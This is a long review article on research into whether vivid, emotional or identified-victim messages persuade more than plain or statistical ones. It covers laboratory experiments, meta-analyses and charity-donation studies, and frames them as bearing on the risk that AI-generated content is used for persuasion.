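# Does vivid emotional content persuade? The evidence and what it means for AI persuasion risk

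## Vividness, identified victims and how persuasion is measured

In persuasion research, a message is vivid if it is concrete, rich in imagery, emotionally interesting or close to the person who receives it. A photograph of one flooded kitchen is vivid, while a table of flood losses by county is plain, or "pallid" in the older literature. Many people who write advertisements and health campaigns believe that vivid messages persuade better. Charities often rely on a related idea, the identifiable-victim effect, the claimed tendency to help one identified person more than unidentified or statistical victims.

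Artificial intelligence has made it more urgent to know whether these beliefs are true. Anyone can now use it to produce moving stories, images of suffering people and realistic video at almost no cost. Because AI produces plain text cheaply too, emotional content adds to the persuasion risk only if it changes minds more than plain text does.

### What makes a message vivid

The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who argued in 1980 that vivid, concrete information influences people more than abstract propositions do. They described information as vivid to the extent that it is "emotionally interesting", "concrete and imagery-provoking", and near to the receiver "in a sensory, temporal, or spatial way" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*).

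That definition has four ingredients, and a message can have one without the others. Concreteness is specific detail. A tax bill for $412.60 is concrete, but few people would call it moving. Imagery is what the receiver pictures, and a serial number is specific but gives people little to picture. Emotion is the feeling the message arouses, and a vague phrase like "unspeakable evil" may arouse it without any detail. Closeness covers recent or nearby events, and things people see for themselves instead of hearing about.

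Sherer and Rogers (1984), in *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, gave 80 students who drank regularly warnings about problem drinking that varied separately in emotional interest, concreteness and closeness. Emotionally interesting information changed the students' intentions to protect themselves, while concrete information was memorable and affected their beliefs. The study was small, but it suggests that researchers who vary all three qualities at once cannot tell which one mattered, and most researchers do vary several together. Across 43 experiments, Blondé and Girandola counted 12 ways of making a message vivid, including adding a photograph, replacing statistics with a personal story, and choosing concrete words over abstract ones.

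Vividness overlaps with emotional appeals and narratives. An emotional appeal is meant to persuade by arousing a feeling such as fear, guilt, pity or outrage. A narrative tells what happened to particular people rather than giving statistics or general arguments. These features don't always occur together, since a bare statistic can frighten people and many narratives are dull.

### Vivid versions usually add information

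Suppose a campaigner wants a town to pay for a crossing guard. A plain appeal might read: "The town should fund a crossing guard at Mill Road. Drivers have injured pedestrians there." A vivid appeal might replace the second sentence with: "Last Tuesday, at half past eight, a delivery van hit seven-year-old Maya as she walked to school on a green light. Her mother heard the brakes from the kitchen."

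The vivid appeal contains facts that the plain one lacks. The accident was recent, it happened when children walk to school, the victim was a child, and she was hit despite having a green light. Each fact is a reason to hire a guard, even for a reader who feels nothing. If readers of the vivid appeal support the guard more strongly, these facts may explain some or all of the difference. A fairer plain version would include them: "Last Tuesday at 8:30 a.m. a delivery van hit a seven-year-old who was walking to school and had a green light." The two versions would then differ only in the name, the mother and the sound of the brakes.

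Published experiments have the same difficulty. *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) used a plain and a vivid version of a health message. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and so makes an accident more likely. The vivid version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", a phrase that adds both an image and the information that the accidents are severe.

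Matching the stated facts does not fully solve the problem, because readers infer things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, put the requirement formally. Let Z be the version of the text that participant i reads, coded 0 or 1, and let B be that participant's beliefs about everything the researcher did not mean to change. The two versions are information equivalent if

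B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every participant i.

Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it only makes the groups alike, on average, before they read. The text itself then shifts their background beliefs. For example, people who read that a country is "a democracy" also think it more likely to be in Europe, so any reluctance to attack it may come partly from where they think it is. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found awareness of this problem in only 14% of them.

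Dafoe and colleagues suggest starting with a placebo test, a question about something the change in wording should not have affected. The kitchen in the vivid appeal implies that families live beside the junction, so a researcher could ask both groups whether Mill Road is residential. If the answers differ, the versions are not equivalent. Stating the missing detail in both versions helps, but they found that this evens out beliefs only about that detail and others closely tied to it.

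Language models can now write both versions, which makes matched pairs easy to produce but doesn't remove the confound. According to *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), steering a model's text towards one feature is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related features. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives length as an example of a feature that can confound such a test, and *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes that changing one feature may also alter a text's topic and meaning. Adjusting for these differences statistically is also difficult, because a numerical summary rich enough to capture everything else about a text also captures whether it is vivid, which leaves no comparable plain texts.

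The extra information is a serious rival explanation because information persuades. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), found that more evidence increased persuasiveness more, on average, than vividness, narrative or illustrations did. The confound can also run the other way, since a researcher who replaces a statistic with a story removes information about how common the problem is and may therefore underestimate the story's effect.

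### Five outcomes that "persuasion" can mean

Imagine a video of the Mill Road accident. It might be real, or it might be a deepfake, meaning realistic video, audio or imagery, made with AI, of something that did not happen. The video could have any of these results:

- People watch it to the end and remember it a week later (attention and memory).
- They believe that the accident happened (belief that an event occurred).
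- They become more favourable to paying for a guard (attitude to a policy).
- They sign a petition or give money (action).
- They pass the video on (sharing).

None of these guarantees the next. A viewer can remember the video perfectly and still think it is fake. Another may believe all of it but oppose the guard because of the cost. Many people who favour a policy never sign anything, and people also share clips because they find them funny or enraging, or to mock them.

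*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. By that definition, remembering or sharing a video is not persuasion. Much of the older research measures only attitudes or intentions (what people say they will do). Blondé and Girandola, for example, gathered experiments that measured one or both. A smoker's stated intention to quit is weaker evidence than actually quitting.

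### Reading the numbers

The measured effect of a vivid message can vary greatly with the comparison group. Comparing people who received the message with people who received nothing, or who read about an unrelated subject, shows whether it works at all. Testing whether it works better than a plain message with the same content requires a group that received the plain message.

In a hypothetical study, three equally large groups rate their support for the crossing guard from 0 to 100. Ratings average 50 among people who read nothing, 56 among readers of the plain appeal, and 58 among readers of the vivid appeal. The standard deviation within each group is 25 points.

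| Comparison | Difference in points | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain appeal against no message | 6 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Vivid appeal against no message | 8 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Vivid appeal against plain appeal | 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A headline that an emotional message moved opinion by 8 points would be accurate, but the emotion and imagery would account for only 2 of those points.

The points column shows effects in percentage points, meaning the gap between groups on a 0–100 scale or in the share of people who act. If 10% of one group sign a petition and 13% of another do, the effect is 3 percentage points. It is also a 30% increase, which sounds larger. Studies that use different scales need a common measure. The effect size d is the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, so an 8-point difference with a standard deviation of 25 gives d = 8/25 = 0.32. The effect size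 r is a correlation, here between the version people received and the rating they gave. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so r is about half of d when effects are small. With the same standard deviation of 25, an r of 0.10 is about 5 points.

A meta-analysis averages such effects over many studies, and the average can hide wide variation. For example, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports an average r of 0.12 in favour of humour across 58 comparisons of humorous with serious messages. The 95% confidence interval, the plausible range for that average, runs from 0.06 to 0.18, so humour seems to help on average. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study is expected to fall, runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so humour could easily make a new message less persuasive. Of the 30 message features in the review, 28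 have a prediction interval that includes both positive and negative values. The amount of evidence is one of the two exceptions.

Averages can also be too high because of publication bias, which occurs when studies with positive results are published more often than studies without them. Suppose again that the true difference between the vivid and the plain appeal is 2 points, and that many researchers test it with 50 people per group. The difference they measure must reach about 10 points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results in the expected direction, every published study will report an effect at least five times the true difference. With 2,000 people per group, the threshold falls to about 1.6 points and the exaggeration mostly disappears.

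Analysts look for this bias with a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average. Blondé and Girandola explain that if the small studies fall mostly on one side, studies with weak or negative results may be missing.

Preregistration addresses the problem earlier, by having researchers publicly record their hypothesis, sample size, main outcome and analysis before they collect data. They then have less freedom to measure five outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect, and others can see which studies were never published. But preregistration doesn't fix badly matched messages. A preregistered comparison of the two original Mill Road appeals still couldn't separate the effect of vividness from the effect of information.

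### Why vividness might help or hurt

Nisbett and Ross expected vivid information to be more persuasive because, as Smith and Shaffer summarise their account, people pay more attention to it, think about it and rehearse it more, and recall it more easily later. A vivid message might also persuade through feeling alone, without most of these steps, if pity for Maya directly makes the reader favour the proposal.

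Vividness may instead weaken persuasion because attention is limited. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, proposed that colourful language and picturesque examples make a message harder to take in. Someone imagining the van and the brakes has less working memory left for the argument for a guard. Disturbing images may also make people stop thinking about the subject. Smith and Shaffer suggest that the effect depends on whether the image fits the argument. A bloody accident fits a warning about alcohol, but their alternative wording, in which reactions slow "to a snail's pace", brings to mind an irrelevant image. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, emphasised the information people have in mind when they make a judgment. Vividness helps persuasion when that information is favourable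 and hurts it when the information is unfavourable.

The elaboration likelihood model is consistent with both expectations. Elaboration is Petty and Cacioppo's term for careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. It ranges from none to full scrutiny of every argument, and it depends on motivation (whether the subject matters to the person) and ability (whether the person has the knowledge and is free from distraction). When both are high, people tend to judge a message by the merits of its arguments, which the model calls the central route. When either is low, they rely more on simple cues such as an attractive speaker or an expert's title, which it calls the peripheral route. The same feature of a message can affect persuasion in several ways. Maya's story might be an argument (the light failed to protect her), act as a cue (it makes the reader sad), or change how much thought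 the reader gives to the rest of the message.

A model in which vividness may help, hurt or do nothing will fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can test it by also varying the quality of the arguments, a method that Smith and Shaffer describe. Careful thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If vividness deepens thought, it should make weak arguments less persuasive. If it distracts people, it should weaken the effect of strong arguments and keep people from scrutinizing weak ones. If it works as an emotional cue, it should help weak arguments as well as strong ones, which is what most concerns people who worry about propaganda.

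The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes that rest on cues. A questionnaire given straight after a sad video could then record a change of mind that disappears within days. The drinking study complicates this, because Sherer and Rogers tested their students again after 48 hours and found that the impact of highly emotional information had grown.

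## Laboratory tests of vivid against plain messages

Psychologists and marketing researchers tested Nisbett and Ross's claim over the next twenty years. Vivid messages were more persuasive than plain ones in some experiments and less persuasive in a few, but many experiments showed no difference.

### A mock trial with guacamole

One well-known positive result, like the drinking study, involves a delay. In *Judgmental biases resulting from differing availabilities of arguments* (1980), Reyes, Thompson and Bower asked participants to act as jurors in the trial of a man accused of drunk driving. Half the jurors read vivid prosecution arguments and plain defence arguments, and the other half read the reverse. One plain prosecution argument was that the man had knocked over a bowl as he left a party, shortly before his arrest. In the vivid version, it was a bowl of guacamole, which splattered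 across a white carpet.

This comparison is fairer than many later ones because both groups learned that the man had knocked something over, and the guacamole and the colour of the carpet have no bearing on whether he was drunk. A reader might still infer from the splatter that he stumbled harder. The design also set vivid arguments directly against plain ones, as happens in a real dispute.

Vividness did not affect the verdicts that jurors gave straight after reading. Two days later, their judgments had shifted towards the side with the vivid arguments. In Blondé and Girandola's summary, vividness had an influence only when jurors had to rely on memory.

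Reyes and colleagues explained this by what jurors could recall. Just after reading, people remember both sides' arguments, but later they forget the plain ones and tend to judge by whatever comes easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If that is right, an experiment that measures attitudes only minutes after the message could miss the effect. Shedler and Manis (1986), whose work Blondé and Girandola also describe, found that vivid information changed both what people could recall and what they concluded. But their statistical analysis gave no sign that the better recall caused the different conclusions, which casts doubt on Reyes and colleagues' explanation.

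### Why the effect seemed elusive

Two years after the mock trial, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Stalking the elusive "vividness" effect* (1982). They concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". It seemed obvious in everyday life, but researchers mostly couldn't produce it in experiments.

Taylor and Thompson attribute much of the confusion to the wide range of imprecise techniques researchers had used to make messages vivid. Some, for instance, compared a film with a printed text, which changes the medium without necessarily making the content more concrete or moving. Smith and Shaffer add that most vividness experiments did not include a manipulation check, a question that shows whether participants found the vivid version more vivid.

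Vivid messages sometimes do worse than plain ones. Poor techniques can't easily explain this result, though they can explain why an experiment finds no effect. If vividness helps persuasion, a weakly vivid message should still help a little or make no difference.

Taylor and Thompson also suspected that laboratory experiments hide an advantage of vividness. Outside the laboratory, a leaflet or an advertisement competes for attention, and a vivid one may do better simply because people notice it. Participants in an experiment usually have one message in front of them and know they are supposed to read it, so they pay attention even if it is plain. If this explanation is right, Nisbett and Ross's claim could still be true, and vividness should help when people are free to ignore the message.

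### People expect vivid messages to persuade

Taylor and Thompson then studied why so many people believe in the effect, working with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood. In *The vividness effect: Elusive or illusory?* (1988), they reported two experiments in which participants judged vivid messages to be more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages changed participants' own attitudes no more than the plain ones did.

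The evidence that attitudes did not change is weak. The attitude result that Blondé and Girandola took from this article comes from only 33 students. The estimated effect is slightly negative (d = −0.11), but with a standard error of 0.34, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.6. The experiments give good reason to distrust people's ratings of persuasiveness, but they do not show that vividness has no effect.

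The gap between ratings and attitudes could still explain the popular belief that vivid messages are more persuasive. People who call a message persuasive are largely predicting how others will respond, and they can do that even if the message didn't change their own opinion. Vivid messages are also easier to remember in some experiments, and people may mistake a memorable message for an effective one.

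Everyday experience rarely corrects the mistake. If a charity director asks her staff which of two leaflets is stronger, they will tend to pick the vivid one. She doesn't see what people who read the vivid leaflet would have thought or given if they had read the plain one, so the belief that vivid messages persuade better could spread among professionals whether or not it is true.

Some researchers count "perceived effectiveness", a rating of how persuasive a message seems, as a measure of persuasion. Collins and her colleagues' results suggest that such ratings will overstate how persuasive vivid messages are.

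### Three conditions that might decide the result

If vividness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, there may be a rule for when it does which. Researchers proposed at least three.

**Distraction.** Frey and Eagly tested the prediction about attention by playing recorded messages to participants. Some knew they were expected to listen carefully, and others could attend to whatever they liked. Frey and Eagly expected the vivid message to persuade the second group more than the plain message did. According to Smith and Shaffer, it persuaded them less, both in the original experiment and in a repeat. This disadvantage did not appear among people who were told to pay attention.

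Blondé and Girandola put the effect at d = −0.46, from 171 students. On the 0–100 scale used earlier, with a standard deviation of 25, that is a loss of 11 to 12 points. The result counts against the explanation that vivid messages fail because participants are artificially attentive, since people who are free to ignore a message are much closer to an ordinary audience. Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful images had distracted students from the arguments.

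**Fit between image and argument.** Smith and Shaffer noticed that a vivid image in one of those messages supported the opposite conclusion. The message argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs", and a reader who pictures such a person about to board a plane will probably want to hear about the threat.

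The first experiment tested memory. Forty-five students each read one of three versions of a message about smoking, drinking and weight. Those who read the version with images that fit the message recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, compared with 4.2 for both the plain version and the version with irrelevant images. Participants rated the two vivid versions as about equally vivid, so vividness alone cannot explain the difference.

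Their second experiment measured attitudes and varied the quality of the arguments, as in the method described earlier. The 288 students had one minute to read a message against publicising terrorist threats. In the version with fitting images, the people making the threats were pranksters, including "a zit-faced Bozo". The version with ill-fitting images closely followed Frey and Eagly's text. Some students read strong arguments and others read weak ones, such as the claim that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The students then rated the policy from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning more agreement with the message.

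| | Plain | Vivid, images do not fit | Vivid, images fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Strong arguments | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

The bottom row indicates how carefully people thought about the arguments. Students who read fitting images distinguished strong arguments from weak ones more sharply than students who read ill-fitting images. This suggests that the first group thought harder and the second was distracted.

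The differences between each vivid version and the plain one were not statistically significant in the full sample, but they were among students who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Students who scored high weighed the arguments regardless of the imagery. But the test of whether the two groups responded differently to vividness narrowly missed significance, so this part of the result is only suggestive.

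The top row shows little sign that vividness worked as an emotional cue. The two vivid versions raised agreement with weak arguments by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, while replacing weak arguments with strong ones in the plain version raised agreement by 2.1 points. But the images were comic or lurid, and a message that aroused real pity or fear might work differently.

Kisielius and Sternthal looked at whether the thoughts a message brings to mind are favourable. A photograph of a large dog on an animal shelter's leaflet might remind one reader of a childhood pet and another of being bitten. Both readers see the same picture and argument, but only the first becomes more likely to visit the shelter.

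The experiments used advertisements for a new shampoo, either in words alone or with line drawings added. Kiwon Seo, who reviewed them in The Athens Journal of Mass Media and Communications (2020), calculated an effect for each of the four comparisons. Three were negative, with r ranging from −0.14 to −0.37, and one was slightly positive at 0.08. Only the −0.37 effect, from a pilot study with 43 people, was statistically significant.

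Kisielius and Sternthal took their results as support for the theory. In their view, the drawings made people think more, and the extra thoughts were less favourable than the advertisement's own claims. Seo suggests that forced exposure may instead have weakened the pictures' effect, since participants had to look at each of 14 pages for five seconds, a long time to spend on a product that few people care about.

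These rules are only useful if a campaigner can apply them in advance. Smith and Shaffer recommend first testing the arguments without imagery to make sure they prompt favourable thoughts, then checking which images the vivid wording brings to mind. A writer who relies on intuition may not notice that "foaming martyrs" makes readers want the warning.

### Pooling the experiments

Single experiments with a few dozen students can't settle much, so researchers have combined them. Three meta-analyses bear directly on vividness, images and emotion.

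Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Four-fifths of the experiments used students, and about the same share took place in the United States. On average, vivid messages had a larger effect than plain ones on attitudes (d = 0.31) and intentions (d = 0.39). The difference in attitudes is about 8 points on the same 0–100 scale.

That figure is probably too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. They describe their findings as unchanged, and both averages do remain above zero, but the effects are little more than half as large. The largest attitude effect in the set (d = 1.82) comes from 40 students who studied chemistry using animated graphics, which has little to do with the kind of persuasion campaigners attempt.

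Missing studies are another reason for caution. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of 57 eligible articles because they could not obtain the text or the necessary numbers. They also excluded experiments whose authors reported a non-significant result without giving averages. This rule tends to remove null results, because researchers are especially likely to leave out the averages when they find no effect.

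Their funnel plots were lopsided, which is a warning sign of publication bias. A formal test for lopsidedness gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.09, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They concluded that bias was unlikely, but p-values this close to the threshold are only weak evidence against it.

Blondé and Girandola also looked for conditions that explain why the experiments disagree:

- Effects were larger in experiments where participants recalled more of the message. Only eight experiments measured both recall and attitudes, however, and they differed in many other ways.
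- Effects on attitudes were larger when participants had more positive thoughts, and larger for positive subjects, such as a product for sale, than for negative ones, such as a health threat. Kisielius and Sternthal's theory predicts both.
- Fit between the images and the arguments made no detectable difference, contrary to what Smith and Shaffer found. Blondé and Girandola could only sort each experiment into "fits" or "does not fit", which may be too crude to detect the difference.
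- Messages that used a personal testimonial had larger effects on intentions than other vivid messages did, though this rests on five experiments.

None of the pooled outcomes was behaviour.

**Adding an image to a text.** Seo's meta-analysis covers a narrower question, whether adding a still image makes a text more persuasive. It includes 20 comparisons from 12 studies, with 2,452 participants. The average effect was r = 0.055, or about 3 points on the same scale, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The effect was this weak even though Seo counted perceived effectiveness among the outcomes, which should have favoured the versions with pictures.

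Some kinds of image had larger effects than others. Photographs had a small positive effect (r = 0.08), while drawings had none. Positive images, such as smiling people, had the largest significant effect (r = 0.19), but only four comparisons tested them. Negative images, such as war casualties and coffins, had an average effect close to zero (r = −0.03, from six comparisons).

These groups are small, and dividing 20 results in several ways will produce some significant differences by chance. Even so, in both Seo's results and Blondé and Girandola's, vividness helped more with pleasant subjects than with grim ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if images of suffering were the most reliable way to change minds.

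**Appeals to feelings against appeals to beliefs.** *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, by Ng, See and Cheung, is the largest of the three meta-analyses, with 133 samples from 22 countries and 29,338 participants. It compares "affective" appeals, which target feelings, with "cognitive" appeals, which target beliefs. An affective appeal might show smiling faces or describe other people's emotions about a product, and a cognitive appeal might list the product's benefits or include a scientific diagram. The outcomes included actual behaviour as well as attitudes and intentions. Affective appeals were slightly more persuasive, by d = 0.105, which is between 2 and 3 points.

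The advantage depended on where the participants lived. Ng and colleagues used an index of each country's individualism, the extent to which people there see themselves as separate from others rather than as part of a group. In strongly individualistic societies, such as the United States and Britain, the two kinds of appeal were about equally persuasive (d = −0.03). In more collectivistic societies, such as China and Japan, affective appeals did better (d = 0.19, about 5 points).

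Ng and colleagues expected cognitive appeals to be more persuasive than emotional ones in individualistic societies, but they were not. The researchers suggest that people in collectivistic societies more readily take on the emotions of others, including those in a message. But this explanation is uncertain, because countries differ in many ways besides individualism and most of the data come from the United States and other English-speaking countries.

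This meta-analysis has two limits as evidence about emotional content in general. First, it compares appeals to feelings with appeals to facts, not the same facts with and without emotion. A tie shows that an appeal to feelings can do about as well as an appeal to facts, but not whether adding emotion to a factual message would improve it. Second, Ng and colleagues excluded narratives, because a story can change beliefs and feelings together, so their result cannot show whether a moving story persuades better than statistics.

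### What a small average predicts

A campaigner might decide from these averages to make every message vivid. How often that would be the right choice depends on how much the effect varies from one message to the next.

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews 30 message features, including vividness and images, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The typical feature had an average effect of about r = 0.10, or 5 points. Vividness had a somewhat larger effect (0.15), and adding images had a smaller one (0.06).

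The table below shows the review's prediction intervals for vividness and images, converted to d, along with the interval that Ng and colleagues report. The last column uses these figures to give a rough estimate of the share of new messages for which the vivid, illustrated or affective version should work better. The estimate assumes that true effects follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Average d | 95% prediction interval | Share of new messages it should improve |
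|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid against plain (attitudes) | 0.31 | −0.34 to 0.98 | about 5 in 6 |
| Text with image against text alone | 0.11 | −0.49 to 0.73 | about 2 in 3 |
| Affective against cognitive appeal | 0.11 | −0.66 to 0.87 | about 3 in 5 |

A campaigner who always chooses the vivid version would therefore be right more often than not, but would make the message less persuasive about one time in six. That estimate is optimistic because it uses the average effect of vividness before outliers were removed. For affective appeals, the odds are only modestly better than even. The intervals are also wide, so in a new setting an affective appeal could plausibly beat a cognitive one by more than 20 points or lose to it by 16.

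The review tested whether the range narrowed under specific conditions, such as printed messages only or a certain audience only, for every feature with enough data. Choosing the most favourable single condition typically raised the average r by just 0.06. Of the 93 prediction intervals calculated for single conditions, 90 still included both positive and negative effects. Some conditions may make the results predictable, but they are probably subtler than the ones researchers usually record, such as the medium or the sex of the audience.

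These figures don't justify confidence that a particular message will persuade better because it is vivid. They also don't show that persuasion fails, because they compare two messages, and the difference could be small even if both were very effective. Small differences can also matter when a message reaches millions of people or an election is close.

To find out, the campaigner has to test that message on a large sample. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.10 requires about 780 participants. The median study in the review had 161, so it had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect that size. Much of the disagreement between the early experiments may reflect samples too small to distinguish a modest advantage from none.

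## One named child against statistics in charity appeals

Most of the laboratory experiments on vividness asked people what they thought or intended, but researchers studying charity appeals often count the money people give. Their work grew out of a comparison the economist Thomas Schelling made in 1968. A six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with coins to save her. But if people hear that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a few more preventable deaths, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

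Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quote this passage in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* and add a real case. In 1987 Jessica McClure, aged 18 months, spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. The same money spent on preventive health care could have saved many more children.

Cases like this one, or the 2015 photograph of the drowned Syrian boy Alan Kurdi, are poor evidence for the identifiable-victim effect, though they made it seem obvious, because they have no comparison group. Television carried the rescue live, and no statistic about child deaths gets that much airtime. Most identified children in need also don't receive donations on that scale. The "Baby Jessica" case may show the effect of attention, not that a named child persuades better than a number when people are looking at both.

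### Four differences between a victim and a statistic

Schelling's girl differs from his hospital patients in several ways at once. Jenni and Loewenstein separated four of them:

- Vividness: people know the girl's age and hair colour, and may feel that they know her.
- Certainty: she will die without help, while statistical deaths are only probable. People often treat a certain loss as worse than an uncertain one of the same average size.
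- Share of the group at risk: she is a group of one, so saving her saves everyone in it. Saving one person among millions seems like a drop in the bucket.
- Timing: she is already ill, which makes refusing her feel blameworthy. Prevention comes before anyone is ill.

They then wrote pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in one of these respects and asked 127 people how important it was to act. In the pair testing vividness, both scenarios described someone lying injured on a remote highway. One mentioned only "a person", and the other described a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of the 85 people who rated the two scenarios separately, 64 rated them equally important, 13 rated helping the anonymous person as more important, and 8 rated helping the secretary as more important.

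The share of the group at risk mattered much more. Participants considered a road-safety programme that would save 25 lives, either out of 50,000 traffic deaths nationwide or out of 25 at a single interchange. In the separate ratings, 44 people gave the interchange priority and 13 the national programme. Certainty also made a difference in separate ratings, but the difference disappeared when people compared the scenarios side by side. On timing, people slightly preferred prevention, which was the opposite of the prediction.

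A second experiment, with 121 visitors to an airport, gave similar results for vividness and a weaker result for the share at risk (p < 0.06). Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of the group saved was the main cause. They also noted that their first test was flawed, because a programme that ends all deaths at one interchange may simply look more effective or better value. The scenarios also can't show what makes people give, because participants could agree that a rescue was important without giving any money.

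### Choosing a victim without describing her

An appeal that names a child almost always reveals her age, sex and country as well, so if people give more, they may be responding to those facts. The crossing-guard example had the same information problem. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided it by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen. They told donors nothing about who it was.

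In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each received $10, and some then lost it by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some givers drew their partner's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Nobody learned who their partner was. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards. Similar shares gave nothing (15% and 19%), so the difference came from how much the rest gave.

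In the field experiment, researchers approached people at an airport, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for an unrelated survey, and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In some letters, the charity had already decided which family would get the house; in others, it would decide later.

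Among the 234 participants, those who read that the choice had already been made gave $2.93 on average, compared with $2.33 for the others. In the first group, 69.5% gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.05).

Readers might have inferred that a charity was better organised if it had already chosen a family. To check this, Small and Loewenstein showed 42 students one letter or the other and asked how likely the money was to reach a needy family and how needy that family would be. The two groups' answers did not differ. Dafoe and colleagues recommend this kind of placebo test, although 42 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

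The same students also reported about equal sympathy for the family under both letters. Small and Loewenstein suspected that a chosen victim arouses more feeling, but acknowledged they had no evidence for it. They suggested that people may feel less when no money of their own is at stake.

### The appeal for Rokia

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments in this field. In the first, a researcher approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid them $5, in one-dollar bills, for a short survey about technology. Each also received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. They decided in private and returned the envelope sealed.

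The statistical letter stated that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate food aid. The other letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was "desperately poor" and faced severe hunger or even starvation. It promised that any money would go to her and that the charity would work with her family to provide food, education and medical care.

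People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.17, a large effect (roughly r = 0.4).

Small and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when people think harder about such a decision. They tried this in three ways:

- Half the participants in the first experiment began with a short lesson. It explained that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, and used Baby Jessica as the example.
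- In another experiment, with 159 people, one group received a combined appeal, in which the statistics accompanied Rokia's photograph and story.
- In a third, with 165 people, participants first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby".

| What people read or did first | Gift after the statistical appeal | Gift after the appeal for Rokia |
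|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first experiment) | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| Nothing (combined-appeal experiment) | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| Statistics added to Rokia's story | – | $1.43 |
| Arithmetic questions | about $1.50 | $1.19 |
| Questions about feelings | about $1.50 | $2.34 |

People gave less to Rokia under every intervention meant to make them more analytical, and none of the interventions increased gifts to the statistical victims. The lesson made giving more consistent between the two appeals, but it did so by reducing the average gift across both from $2.00 to $1.31.

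Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they should give Rokia less. Small and colleagues tested this with another 99 people. Half read a version of the lesson saying that people react more to specific victims, and half read a version saying that people react less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and the average gift ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 across the four groups.

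They argue that reading about Rokia arouses sympathy, which calculation then suppresses, while statistics arouse too little sympathy to suppress. The evidence that Rokia arouses more sympathy is thin. Participants in the first experiment rated how upset, sympathetic, touched and morally responsible they felt, and those who read about Rokia did not score significantly higher (p = 0.18). Their ratings did correlate more strongly with their donations (r = 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

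The two letters also differ in much more than whether they name a child. Rokia's letter describes what a gift will do, while the statistical letter describes only the problem. A reader with five dollars could reasonably conclude that the money would help one girl in Mali but make no visible difference to 11 million Ethiopians. Comparing Rokia's letter with and without added statistics is a cleaner test, because both groups read the same text about her. Adding the statistics reduced giving by almost a dollar, perhaps because they reminded people how many others would get no help.

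### One child or eight

In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested whether identifying the people in need works for groups too. They told students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight who needed a very expensive drug to survive. Some students saw names, ages and photographs, and others saw no identifying details.

People contributed more for a single identified child than for eight identified children, one unidentified child, or eight unidentified children. They also felt more distress about the single identified child, which partly explained the difference in contributions. Kogut and Ritov argued that people see one person as a coherent whole and respond more strongly to her than to a group.

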